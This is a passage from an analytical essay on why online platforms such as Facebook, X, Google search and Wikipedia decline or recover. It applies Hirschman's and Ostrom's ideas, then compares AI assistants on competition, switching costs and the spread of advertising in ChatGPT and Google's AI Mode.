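By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Most of the rest went to videos, especially Reels, the short clips by strangers that an algorithm picks for each user. Over the previous two years, these shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram.

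TikTok had made this kind of feed popular. Young adults in the United States cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had TikTok spent 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook because of it. Meta copied TikTok, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024.

But TikTok was only one of the causes Boasberg identified. Faster mobile networks had made it easy to watch videos anywhere, and better algorithms could find videos that suited each person. People had also moved their conversations into private messages and group chats. Many no longer cared about posts from Facebook friends they had accepted more than a decade earlier. Meta's staff complained internally that they were running out of friends' posts to show.

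Meta's response to TikTok partly fits Doctorow's account and partly fits Harris's. Reels carried fewer ads than Facebook's main feed, and TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6 percent of its advertising revenue in 2022. But in a test on Instagram, users with Reels also spent 48 percent more time on the app than a group from whom Meta withheld them.

The lighter advertising on Reels may not last. Meta started its mobile app and Stories (disappearing posts) with few ads, added more once people were used to the products, and has begun to do the same with Reels. Boasberg thought Reels had fewer ads because it was new, while the FTC attributed this to competition. Either way, users saw fewer ads while Meta was trying to win them over, much as in the first stage of Doctorow's sequence.

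The new feed is probably better for people who open Instagram to be entertained and worse for those who joined to see relatives' photos. Users tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends, but when Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20 percent in some feeds and cut it by 20 percent in others, the time people spent hardly changed in either group. Boasberg gave more weight to their behaviour than to their answers. But time spent is a doubtful measure of quality. Bing's users searched more when a bug made its results worse, and someone who watches videos for an hour may later wish they had stopped after ten minutes.

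AI-generated videos have widened the disagreement. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) examined 516 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned "AI slop", a common name for cheap, mass-produced AI content. Many people complained of distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and scenes of cruelty to animals, while others found the videos entertaining. The posts and comments came from forums where people discuss such videos, so they do not show what most users think. They also do not show that the videos are driving people away, and one video about a family of cats had 186.5 million views.

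### Would users prefer a world without the platform?

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether people use social networks only because everyone else does. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone at their university deactivate it, themselves included. The researchers told the students that the offers might be carried out.

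| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

A student who quits TikTok while others stay misses the videos and jokes that everyone else is talking about, but there is less to miss if everyone quits. The $59 therefore partly measures how much students want to avoid being left out, and treating it as the value of TikTok would greatly overstate what its users gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' $32 for Facebook may partly measure the same thing, although this does not affect their comparison of people with and without ads.

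These results support Doctorow's claim that people may keep using a service that makes them worse off. But they come from students who imagined only four weeks in a world without the platform, and they do not show that either app has got worse. They also give little reason to think that more rivals would help, since TikTok and Instagram already compete fiercely and many students would still pay to be rid of either one.

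### What happened when people left X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Within six months he had cut its staff by about 80 percent, including many of the people who dealt with abuse. In a 2025 study of English-language posts, Daniel Hickey and colleagues found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher after the purchase than in the months before, and stayed high until at least May 2023. They found no fall in the activity of fake accounts, which Musk had promised to remove. The rise in hate speech began just before the sale, and they could not trace it to any particular policy. Some users wanted looser moderation and may think the site has improved.

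Many users who disliked the changes tried Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose users can follow one another. It reached about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022, then lost more than half of them. Jiahui He and colleagues tracked 136,009 people who had moved there from Twitter and found that many kept using both. On average, only about 6 percent of the accounts a migrant followed on Twitter had also moved.

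Twitter made it harder for people to find one another elsewhere. In December 2022 it banned posts that promoted accounts on Mastodon, Facebook and several other networks, but dropped the rule within days after an outcry. In 2023 it ended free access to its data, which outside tools had used to match people's Twitter contacts with their Mastodon accounts.

Bluesky, a network that began as a project inside Twitter, opened to everyone in February 2024 and had more than 40 million accounts by late 2025. Its users can share lists of people to follow, so newcomers can quickly find some of their old contacts. Dorian Quelle and colleagues tracked more than 300,000 academics on Twitter from 2023 to early 2025 and found that 18 percent had moved to Bluesky. Those who reconnected with more of their old contacts there were more active later. Academics often know one another and have similar reasons for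 leaving, so they are probably among the easiest groups to move.

Most people did not move from X to its rivals. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 21 percent of American adults said they used X, 8 percent used Threads and 4 percent used Bluesky. In 2021, 23 percent said they used Twitter, as X was then called, although Pew has since changed how it conducts the survey.

Meta launched Threads in July 2023 and let people sign up with their Instagram accounts and immediately follow the same people. This was a large advantage, and 100 million people signed up within five days. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated in January 2026 that Threads had about 141 million daily users on phones and X about 125 million, though X had far more visitors on the web. The fastest-growing challenger therefore belonged to a company that already had a copy of people's contacts.

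Advertisers left Twitter faster than users did because they had no social connections there to lose. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. A company that needed the money might have restored the old moderation policies to win advertisers back. Musk instead publicly told departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he did not want their money, and in 2024 X sued a group of them for what it called an illegal boycott.

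## Which conditions went with decline, survival or recovery?

Six conditions might explain why some services got worse and others didn't: who pays for the service, who governs it, whether users can judge its quality, what they lose by leaving, how hard outsiders try to game it, and how many rivals it has. Musk's ownership of X illustrates the first two. He could turn advertisers away because he controlled the company and was rich enough to absorb the losses, and few owners of other services could have done the same.

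| Case | Who pays | Can users judge quality? | Cost of leaving | Who governs | Gaming by outsiders | Rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, around 2000 | Advertisers | Mostly | Almost none | Company | Heavy | Many | Better results than its rivals |
| Google search, 2009–2022 | Advertisers | Partly | Little, but habits are strong | Company | Very heavy | One of any size | No proven overall decline, but little to lose from one |
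| New York World and Journal, 1895–1898 | Readers, advertisers | Rarely | Almost none | One owner each | Unclear | Many | Less accurate |
| New York Times, from 1896 | Readers, advertisers | Rarely | Almost none | One owner | Unclear | Many | Recovered |
| French local dailies after a new paper opened | Readers, advertisers | Partly | Almost none | Owners | Unclear | One more than before | Fewer journalists, less hard news |
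| Britannica, 1990s | Readers | Rarely | None for new buyers | Company | Little | Several cheap ones | Lost its market, but articles stayed good |
| English Wikipedia | Donors | Partly | None for readers, high for writers | Volunteers and a charity | Heavy | Few | Stayed accurate, lost many editors after 2007 |
| Croatian Wikipedia, 2011–2020 | Donors | Partly | Little | A few administrators | Heavy, from inside | One close substitute | Captured, then began to recover |
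| Digg, 2010 | Advertisers | Yes | Little | Company | Some | Several | Collapsed |
| Stack Overflow, since 2022 | Advertisers, business customers | Mostly | Almost none | Company and volunteers | Some | AI assistants | Few new questions, but harder ones |
| LessWrong, since 2009 | Donors | Partly | Little | A small team | One persistent user | Many blogs | Declined, then recovered |
| Facebook, 2006–2014 | Advertisers | Not privacy | High | Founder | Some | Dozens, then few | More tracking |
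| Twitter/X, since 2022 | Mostly advertisers | Partly | High | One owner | Heavy | Several | More hate speech, but most users stayed |

These entries are judgements, and several could reasonably go the other way. Facebook appears as a decline because it tracked people more closely, but someone who cared mainly about its features might say it improved over the same years.

Thirteen cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Even if each condition were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the conditions tend to occur together. Companies or private owners ran all nine services that depended on advertising, while the three that depended on donations were all non-profit. A difference between the two groups could come from funding, ownership or both.

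Forgotten platforms are missing too, so any pattern may partly reflect which services seemed worth writing about.

### What each condition explains

Five of the nine services that depended on ads got worse in some way, as did two of the four that did not, which is no meaningful difference with so few cases. Advertising could explain the declines of Digg, Facebook, X and the yellow press, but Google sold ads while it was pulling ahead of its rivals, and the New York Times recovered with the help of advertisers.

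Some advertisers favoured better quality. Those who bought space from Ochs wanted to reach respectable readers, and many who left X objected to what appeared beside their ads. Losing advertising did more consistent damage than having it. American papers cut political editors after Craigslist took their classified ads, and French national papers cut journalists after television began to compete for advertisers.

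How hard it is to leave a platform seems to affect what happens after it declines more than whether it declines. Facebook and X got worse in some respects but kept most of their users, who would have lost their contacts by leaving. Digg's users had little to lose and went to Reddit. But readers of the World and the Journal could have switched for a cent, and many stayed, perhaps because they could not tell which stories were wrong. Google's users could also switch easily, but about a third of them never thought about it.

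Attacks by outsiders do not predict decline well either. Google and English Wikipedia are among the most attractive targets on the internet, and neither collapsed. Google had money and engineers, and Wikipedia had thousands of volunteers and their bots. LessWrong struggled with a single user's fake accounts because it had only a few volunteers to maintain old software. The number of people defending a service and the tools they have may matter more than the number attacking it.

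Decline went with having few rivals in some cases but not others. Google had only one sizable rival when it learned that it could lower quality at little cost, and Facebook extended its tracking once most of its rivals had gone. But French papers cut their newsrooms when a rival arrived, and Digg ruined its site while trying to catch up with competitors. Google and the New York Times rose in crowded markets. A lack of market growth helps explain the French cuts, since a new paper mostly divided an existing readership, but it does not explain Digg, which collapsed while social media was growing quickly.

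Non-profit control fits English Wikipedia but not the Croatian edition, which a small group of administrators captured. Nobody captured the Serbian edition, although it has the same charity, software and basic principles and opened in the same month. Each edition has readers on about four million devices a month. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people to find out why only the Croatian edition was captured. Most were volunteers on one of the two editions or on teams that work across all of Wikipedia.

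The Serbian and Croatian editions were both worth capturing because they had large audiences and readers who cared about national history. They differed in who could gain power and what limited it. A founder of the Serbian edition said that at first anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months could appoint others. This produced a politically mixed group, which one editor estimated was about half liberal and half right-wing. On the Croatian edition, one administrator was for a time practically the only active person who could appoint others, and he promoted people he liked.

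The Serbian edition also had a written procedure for removing an administrator. Only recently active editors whose accounts were at least three months old could vote, which made it harder to rig the result with fake accounts. In June 2021 the Croatian page on administrators still had no procedure for removing one. According to a volunteer who works across editions, an ally of the ruling group fabricated the technical data meant to expose fake accounts.

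The interviews took place in 2022, after the outcome was known, and only four of the participants worked mainly on the Serbian edition. That edition also had more editors who could resist a takeover, about 318 active in an average month compared with 181. It had some bias too, as an early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings. Still, the two editions have more in common than any other pair in the table, and comparing them suggests that non-profit status matters less than whether members can remove the people in charge.

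### Does rivalry protect only what users can see?

No single condition explains the outcomes, but the number of rivals may affect different kinds of quality differently. Competition may protect the qualities that users can see and act on, but fail to protect, or wear down, those they cannot.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that competition improves the quality users can see but not the quality they can't. Bing's faster pages pushed Google to speed up. Facebook let people turn off Beacon, which they could see, but kept collecting data they could not see. Early search engines hid paid placements while competing for visitors. In the English hospital market of the 1990s, stronger competition went with shorter waits but more deaths after heart attacks.

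The rule would be refuted if a rival's arrival caused a visible quality to fall even though users could leave, or caused a hidden quality to rise. A hidden quality that stayed the same would not refute it, because rivalry would only have failed to protect that quality. Britannica's articles stayed good while cheap discs ruined its business, so rivalry does not always reduce hidden quality, but this is consistent with the rule. The second half of the rule is therefore easy to satisfy.

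Digg is a case of the first kind. It copied Facebook and Twitter, and its users immediately saw that the site was worse, but it did not recover. The search engines of 1997 are also evidence against the rule, because several competed and users could see that the results were poor. In both markets, competition eventually let users move to a better service, but it did not make the declining service improve.

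There are also cases of the second kind. When Republican papers left out the Teapot Dome leases, most city readers could buy an independent paper that reported them. The Daily Telegraph exposed the BBC's misleading edit of Trump's speech a year after the broadcast. Insurance ratings improved when a second agency challenged the established one, although few customers can judge an insurer's finances themselves. So the second half of the rule does not always hold, though credit ratings and the yellow press fit it.

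These examples better fit a narrower claim, that competition protects a quality when someone has the means and a reason to reveal it, and users who learn of a problem can leave. The Telegraph had a reason to embarrass the BBC, whereas Moody's and S&P could expect years to pass before defaults exposed a generous rating. The English hospital reforms of 2006 may be another example, since the government published information on quality and let patients choose their hospital, though researchers dispute whether competition caused the improvement that followed.

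Even the narrower rule has exceptions. Students can see what TikTok does to their time, and many would pay for everyone to quit, but a student who quit alone would lose out. The rule also comes from the cases that contradicted the first one, so those cases cannot test it. A fair test would need new cases, such as markets where independent testers began publishing results at different times.

### Leaving and complaining

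In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman offered an explanation of why some declining organizations recover. Dissatisfied people can use exit, which means leaving, as when a customer buys from a competitor. They can also use voice, which means trying to change the organization from within by complaining, protesting or voting. Managers can see from exit that something is wrong, and they can also learn from voice what it is. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and speak up.

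Hirschman thought that exit, which economists usually welcome, could weaken voice. In his example, a state school gets worse and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. The school loses the people who would have complained most effectively, and the remaining families tolerate the decline. In such cases, he argued, a monopoly could be better than competition that draws away the most demanding customers.

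LessWrong's best writers similarly left for their own blogs, so fewer people with the standing to improve the forum remained. Kagi might also draw away some of Google's most demanding searchers, though Google loses almost no revenue when they subscribe to Kagi. Nobody knows whether Google would have listened to them if they had stayed.

Hirschman also thought that a company recovers best when some customers react quickly and others slowly, because the quick ones alert it to the problem while the slow ones keep it in business long enough to fix it. Digg lost users too fast to recover. Most of Google's users stay even if the service gets worse, so the company gets little warning.

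Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, apply Hirschman's ideas to online communities and divide voice into two kinds. "Affective voice" is posting, arguing and trying to persuade. "Effective voice" is taking part in a process whose result binds the people in charge, such as a vote. Most platforms give users many ways to complain but almost no way to take part in decisions.

Leaving may also have less effect online than Hirschman expected. Someone who quits one Reddit forum in disgust and joins another has left the moderators but not the company, which may learn something useful for advertising from the move. Frey and Schneider point out that platforms can therefore offer endless choice between groups while the same few companies control all of them.

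Facebook let users vote on its privacy policy, but far too few took part in 2012 for the result to bind the company. Reddit's moderators had no formal vote. A revolt in 2015 helped bring down the chief executive but gave users no say in what later managers did, and the protest of 2023 won only a few exemptions.

On the early Wikipedia, leaving was the stronger threat. In 2002 the project had little more than 20,000 articles and no foundation, board or arbitration committee, according to the interview *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011). The Spanish contributors complained about ads and then left with the articles, though it is uncertain whether this made Wales rule ads out. The interview set off a new argument between Sanger and Wales about who had wanted ads, according to The Signpost's *In the news* (2011).

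In the recoveries, complaints or departures mattered only once someone with the power to change course acted on them. At the New York Times, that person was Ochs, who took over the paper when it was losing money. LessWrong recovered after a small donor-supported team replaced the software and let writers keep their outside blogs. Google corrected its AI summaries within weeks after one recommended glue on pizza, because everyone could see the mistake and the company controlled the feature.

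A single person with that much power can also make things worse, as Musk's critics say he did at Twitter. People can easily conclude after a recovery that the right person was in charge, but judging that beforehand is much harder.

### Rules that users make for themselves

Ochs and the LessWrong team could act alone, but volunteers who share a project have to agree. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied this problem among fishers, farmers and villagers who share resources that can run out, such as fish stocks and irrigation water. She found many groups that had managed these resources for generations, though economists had often assumed that people would ruin them unless a government or private owner took control.

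Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups shared. She and her colleagues found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much they may take, but no specific rule reliably went with success. She then looked for more general conditions and settled on eight, as she recounts in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, a lecture she published after winning the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. These conditions have rough counterparts on information platforms.

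| Ostrom's condition | Example from an information platform |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | MetaFilter charges new members five dollars |
| Rules suit local conditions, and costs match benefits | NoSleep's commenters must treat horror stories as true |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | German Wikipedia's volunteers voted to ban AI-written articles |
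| Monitors are users or answer to them | Slashdot gives regular readers points to rate comments |
| Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | LessWrong limits how often people with poorly rated comments can post |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Missing on Croatian Wikipedia, where complaints dragged on for years |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules | Missing on Reddit in 2023, when the company warned protesting moderators that it could replace them |
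| Small groups belong to larger ones that also have a role | Wikipedia's language editions share a global community |

A review of more than 100 studies of natural resources found that two-thirds supported the pattern that lasting systems met most of the conditions and failed ones did not. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) notes that researchers have also applied the conditions to Usenet groups, but *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) cautions that there has been only limited research on how well the conditions suit digital projects.

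The comparison with fishing is imperfect because reading an article does not use it up. But people can use up the time of volunteers who check edits or remove spam, and the patience of readers who have to sift through bad posts. MetaFilter's fee and NoSleep's moderators protected this time and patience.

Ostrom's experiments also suggest why it matters who makes the rules. Groups in a laboratory shared a resource that paid best if everyone took less than they were tempted to. Those who talked and adopted their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the highest possible return. In a similar experiment, Colombian villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. Some were given a limit set by outsiders, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. These villagers took more than those who had no limit but could talk to one another.

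Self-government is not necessary for quality, though. Hacker News belongs to an investment firm that pays its moderators, and Ochs ran his newspaper without giving readers a vote. Self-government can also fail, as it did on Croatian Wikipedia, where the administrators came from the community they went on to control.

Croatian Wikipedia's recovery depended heavily on the last of Ostrom's conditions, the larger community. Editors had complained since about 2007, and newspapers had covered the problem since 2010 (Smallbones 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*, The Signpost). Critics inside the edition could speak, but the administrators could block them. In November 2020, volunteers from across Wikipedia's editions banned the group's leader from all of them. Croatian editors could then rebuild the edition. By July 2022 they had adopted basic rules for administrators, although Kharazian and colleagues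 found that a policy on blocking users was still under discussion that October.

The Wikimedia Foundation had not prevented the takeover, and an official there told Smallbones that it had not adequately understood some of the risks. The outside expert the foundation asked to investigate thought separate editions had made the problem worse. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can read one another's articles, but since 2003 contributors had been able to sort themselves into editions by political outlook. Critics who moved to a neighbouring edition weakened the opposition in the one they left, much as the parents in Hirschman's example did when they left the school.

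The expert recommended that the editions choose administrators together and consider merging again. A merger would give readers fewer encyclopedias, but it would force editors with different views to argue over the same articles. Kharazian and colleagues consider the separation at best an incomplete explanation of the capture, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions had also separated and were not captured.

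## How do AI assistants compare on those conditions?

AI assistants have more strong rivals than web search has had for two decades, but their makers have begun to fund them with advertising, as search engines do. Users have no formal say in how any of the big assistants develops. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Google's two founders hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Someone who dislikes a change can complain or leave, so it matters how good the alternatives are and how much people lose by switching.

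### Who uses which assistant?

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the same month, up 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people a month used Meta AI, which it builds into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In China, where the American assistants are not officially available, ByteDance's Doubao reportedly had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2025.

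Estimates of market share vary widely. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT four-fifths of the sessions on six chatbots in September 2026, with no rival reaching 10 percent. Three months earlier, Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had reported an estimate of less than half. The figures depend heavily on what analysts count. Someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a month and Gemini twice counts as one user of each, but ChatGPT gets 95 percent of that person's sessions.

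Graphite's estimate also leaves out Meta AI. It uses Similarweb data, in which the Gemini figures omit the Gemini features inside Google Search and the DeepSeek figures omit other companies that run DeepSeek's models. ChatGPT's lead is therefore probably smaller than 81 percent suggests, though still large.

Claude's growth shows that a challenger can gain users quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that its website had 111 million visitors in August 2026, up from 16.8 million a year earlier, and its phone apps had 157 million monthly users, up from 9.1 million. Most of the growth in web visits came between January and April. OpenAI started showing ads in February, but Anthropic was also in a highly publicized dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic's models were improving. Nobody has determined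 how much each of these contributed to the growth.

EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to rise again, so many of Claude's new users may have added it as a second assistant or never used one regularly before. Older but more direct evidence suggests that multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, was uncommon. In late 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, estimated that fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant.

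### What does a user lose by leaving?

AI assistants have hardly any of the network effect that keeps people on Facebook. An answer is just as useful if none of the user's friends have the same app, and trying a rival takes a minute and is usually free. In this respect, assistants are much more like search engines than social networks.

AI assistants collect more information about each person than search engines do. ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, and Gemini and Claude have similar features. People can also connect their email, calendars and files. After a year of use, an assistant may have details of someone's diet, job and half-finished novel, while a rival would have to start from nothing. Google has an advantage because it already holds many people's email and photos. In January 2026 it began letting American subscribers connect them to Gemini.

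Challengers have tried to make leaving easier, much as Facebook did when it gave MySpace users a tool to bring their messages across. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a way to import memories into Claude. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old assistant, asking it to list everything it remembers, then pastes the reply into Claude. Google soon offered something similar for Gemini. ChatGPT users can also download their full history. A pasted summary loses detail, and connected accounts have to be set up again, but users don't need to persuade their friends to move too.

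Switching is easier still for companies that build products on top of these models. Many suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a developer can sometimes change supplier by editing a web address and a model name. In practice, developers also have to rewrite and test instructions they tuned for the old model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11 percent of the business teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year. But it estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had halved since 2023, to about a quarter. Rivals can gain a lot of market share in a growing market by winning new projects, even if few existing customers switch.

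Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest thing to a fork. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have released many of them. If DeepSeek made its own app worse, another company could offer the same model without the changes. But like a copy of Wikipedia, the model would go out of date unless someone kept improving it, and training a new model costs far more than editing an encyclopedia.

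Defaults have the opposite effect. Google puts Gemini on Android phones and in Chrome, and in January 2026 Apple chose Gemini models as the basis for a new version of Siri. The court order in the search case bars Google from making exclusive deals for the Gemini app, but the Bing experiment showed that habit alone can keep people on a default.

Meta goes further by using the lock-in of a social network. People open WhatsApp because their friends are there, and Meta AI is built into the app. In January 2026 Meta stopped other companies' general-purpose chatbots from operating inside WhatsApp. Italian and EU competition authorities objected, and Meta later reopened access in Europe for a fee.

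### How advertising came to ChatGPT

At first, competition kept ads out of ChatGPT. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and at the start of December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" and told staff to put off advertising and several other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. This is what Doctorow's account predicts when a strong rival appears.

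On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced it would test ads on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Fortune (2026) cited the huge cost of running the models as a motive, and noted that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app.

The ads appeared in the United States on February 9. OpenAI promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* reports that the ads sat below the answers with a "sponsored" label, and that OpenAI kept them out of conversations on sensitive topics. Advertisers received total views and clicks but did not see conversations. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages, but paying Go subscribers could not turn them off.

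The journalist John Battelle, who has written a history of Google, thought OpenAI's ads looked harmless but recognized the pattern from Google's first ads and Facebook's in 2012 (*First Look at OpenAI Ads*, 2026). OpenAI chose ads by conversation topic, past chats and earlier clicks, and reserved the right to introduce "additional formats, objectives and buying models".

ChatGPT's ad business grew fast. *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 paper on sponsored recommendations, cites reports that ad revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. By August 31 the rate was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On October 21 OpenAI extended ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the late-August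 number as 20,000.

On October 5, 9to5Google reported a new format, an ad that appears while ChatGPT is still working on an answer. An ad below an answer is easy to ignore because the reader already has what they came for, but someone waiting has nothing else to look at. The new format also lets OpenAI earn money from a delay, which slightly weakens its reason to shorten the wait. But users notice slow answers and can go elsewhere, so competition should limit this temptation.

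Estimates of ad load vary with the questions asked. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses, but in only 6.7 percent of those about games. Robinson works for Evertune, which sells marketing software. The largest independent study found far fewer ads, about one for every 35 conversations.

In that study, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. More than half of the ads came from retailers and information companies. All the ads were clearly separate from the answers, which supports OpenAI's promise on this point.

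Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell 2 percent with each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that held across the whole range, the odds for an account from a neighbourhood where the median income was $50,000 higher would be 36 percent as high. The researchers found no significant difference by race, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

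The study cannot show what causes the income gap. OpenAI may not be targeting poorer people, since advertisers choose their own audiences and the simulated accounts may have talked about different things. But people who can afford a more expensive subscription see no ads. If the finding applies to real users, then among those who do see ads, poorer people see more of them.

### Google's ads and Anthropic's promise

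Google had been putting ads into AI answers for longer. It extended them to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and later to AI Mode, its conversational search. In late October 2026 it announced AI Mode ads for ten more countries, including India and Canada, and began showing them in response to follow-up questions in the United States (Sood 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and Britain by the end of the year (Schwartz 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*).

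Google announced the expansion on the day it reported its quarterly results. Search revenue had risen 12 percent to $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). But growth had slowed for a second quarter, and Google cited lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason (Southern, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single AI Mode answer with four sponsored placements.

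Competition may have contributed to this indirectly. ChatGPT pushed Google to offer conversational answers, which many people like. Those answers earned less than a page of links, which gave Google a reason to put more ads in them. The same competition could therefore give users both a better product and more ads.

The Gemini app itself still had no ads in early December 2026, but Google was preparing to add them. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) found that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the app. The ads would use clues from several messages to work out what someone might buy. Google later made the job's title less explicit but kept the description. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported the same plans. In January, Google had said only that it had no current plans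 for ads in the app, so it has not broken a promise.

In February 2026, days before ChatGPT's ads appeared, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, and it advertised the decision during the Super Bowl. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the promise as of May ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence over answers, and product placements that the user has not asked for. Anthropic left open the possibility of reconsidering, but said it would explain why if it did.

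Anthropic can keep this promise more easily than OpenAI could. It gets about 45 percent of its revenue from developers who build on its models, according to Rijo's report on Claude, and it has far fewer free users to support. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may want more revenue, as Facebook's did.

The promise may not attract many users by itself. Most people Forrester surveyed for *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* were willing to accept ads in return for free access, and in Europe hardly anyone paid to remove ads from Facebook and Instagram. Forrester's respondents objected more to ads that blur the line between help and promotion. Microsoft's Copilot comes closer to blurring that line than ChatGPT does. It shows ads below the answer, but introduces them with a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation.

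Meta can profit from its assistant without putting ads in it. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries.

| Assistant | Latest user figures | Main sources of money | Ads in late 2026 | What makes leaving harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | Subscribers, businesses, advertisers | On the free and Go versions | Memory, habit |
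| Gemini | 1 billion a month | Google's other businesses, subscribers | Planned for the app, already in AI Mode | Google accounts, phone and browser defaults |
| Claude | 157 million a month on phones | Businesses, subscribers | None, with a promise | Memory |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (2025) | Meta's advertising | Conversations help target ads elsewhere | Its place inside WhatsApp and Instagram |
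| DeepSeek and other open-weight models | Unknown, since anyone can run them | Varies | Depends on who runs the model | Almost nothing |

Advertising also gives companies a reason to collect data without users seeing it. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) recorded the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots while entering a sensitive question. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media firms, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft's analytics service. Much of this may be careless use of ordinary website tools, since chatbots without ads use them too. Privacy was still poor with 20 chatbots competing, as it was when Facebook's Beacon collected data without users' knowledge.

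### Does rivalry push prices or ads harder?

Users have gained a lot from the competition so far. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged developers $30 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which people preferred to the original GPT-4 in blind comparisons. Better chips and methods explain some of this 200-fold drop, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

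DeepSeek's arrival shows the effect of a rival more clearly. In January 2025 the company released R1, a free model that works through problems step by step, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and promised to bring forward some releases. By the end of the month, OpenAI had given free users their first reasoning model, o3-mini. OpenAI had already planned to launch it, so DeepSeek may have affected only how generous the terms were.

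Companies have also given their products away to attract users. In late 2025 OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, and Google gave 18 months of a paid Gemini plan to customers of Jio, a big Indian phone network. Before the Chinese New Year in 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for promotions, including free bubble tea ordered through its Qwen assistant. China's food-delivery companies had tried to attract customers in the same way the year before.

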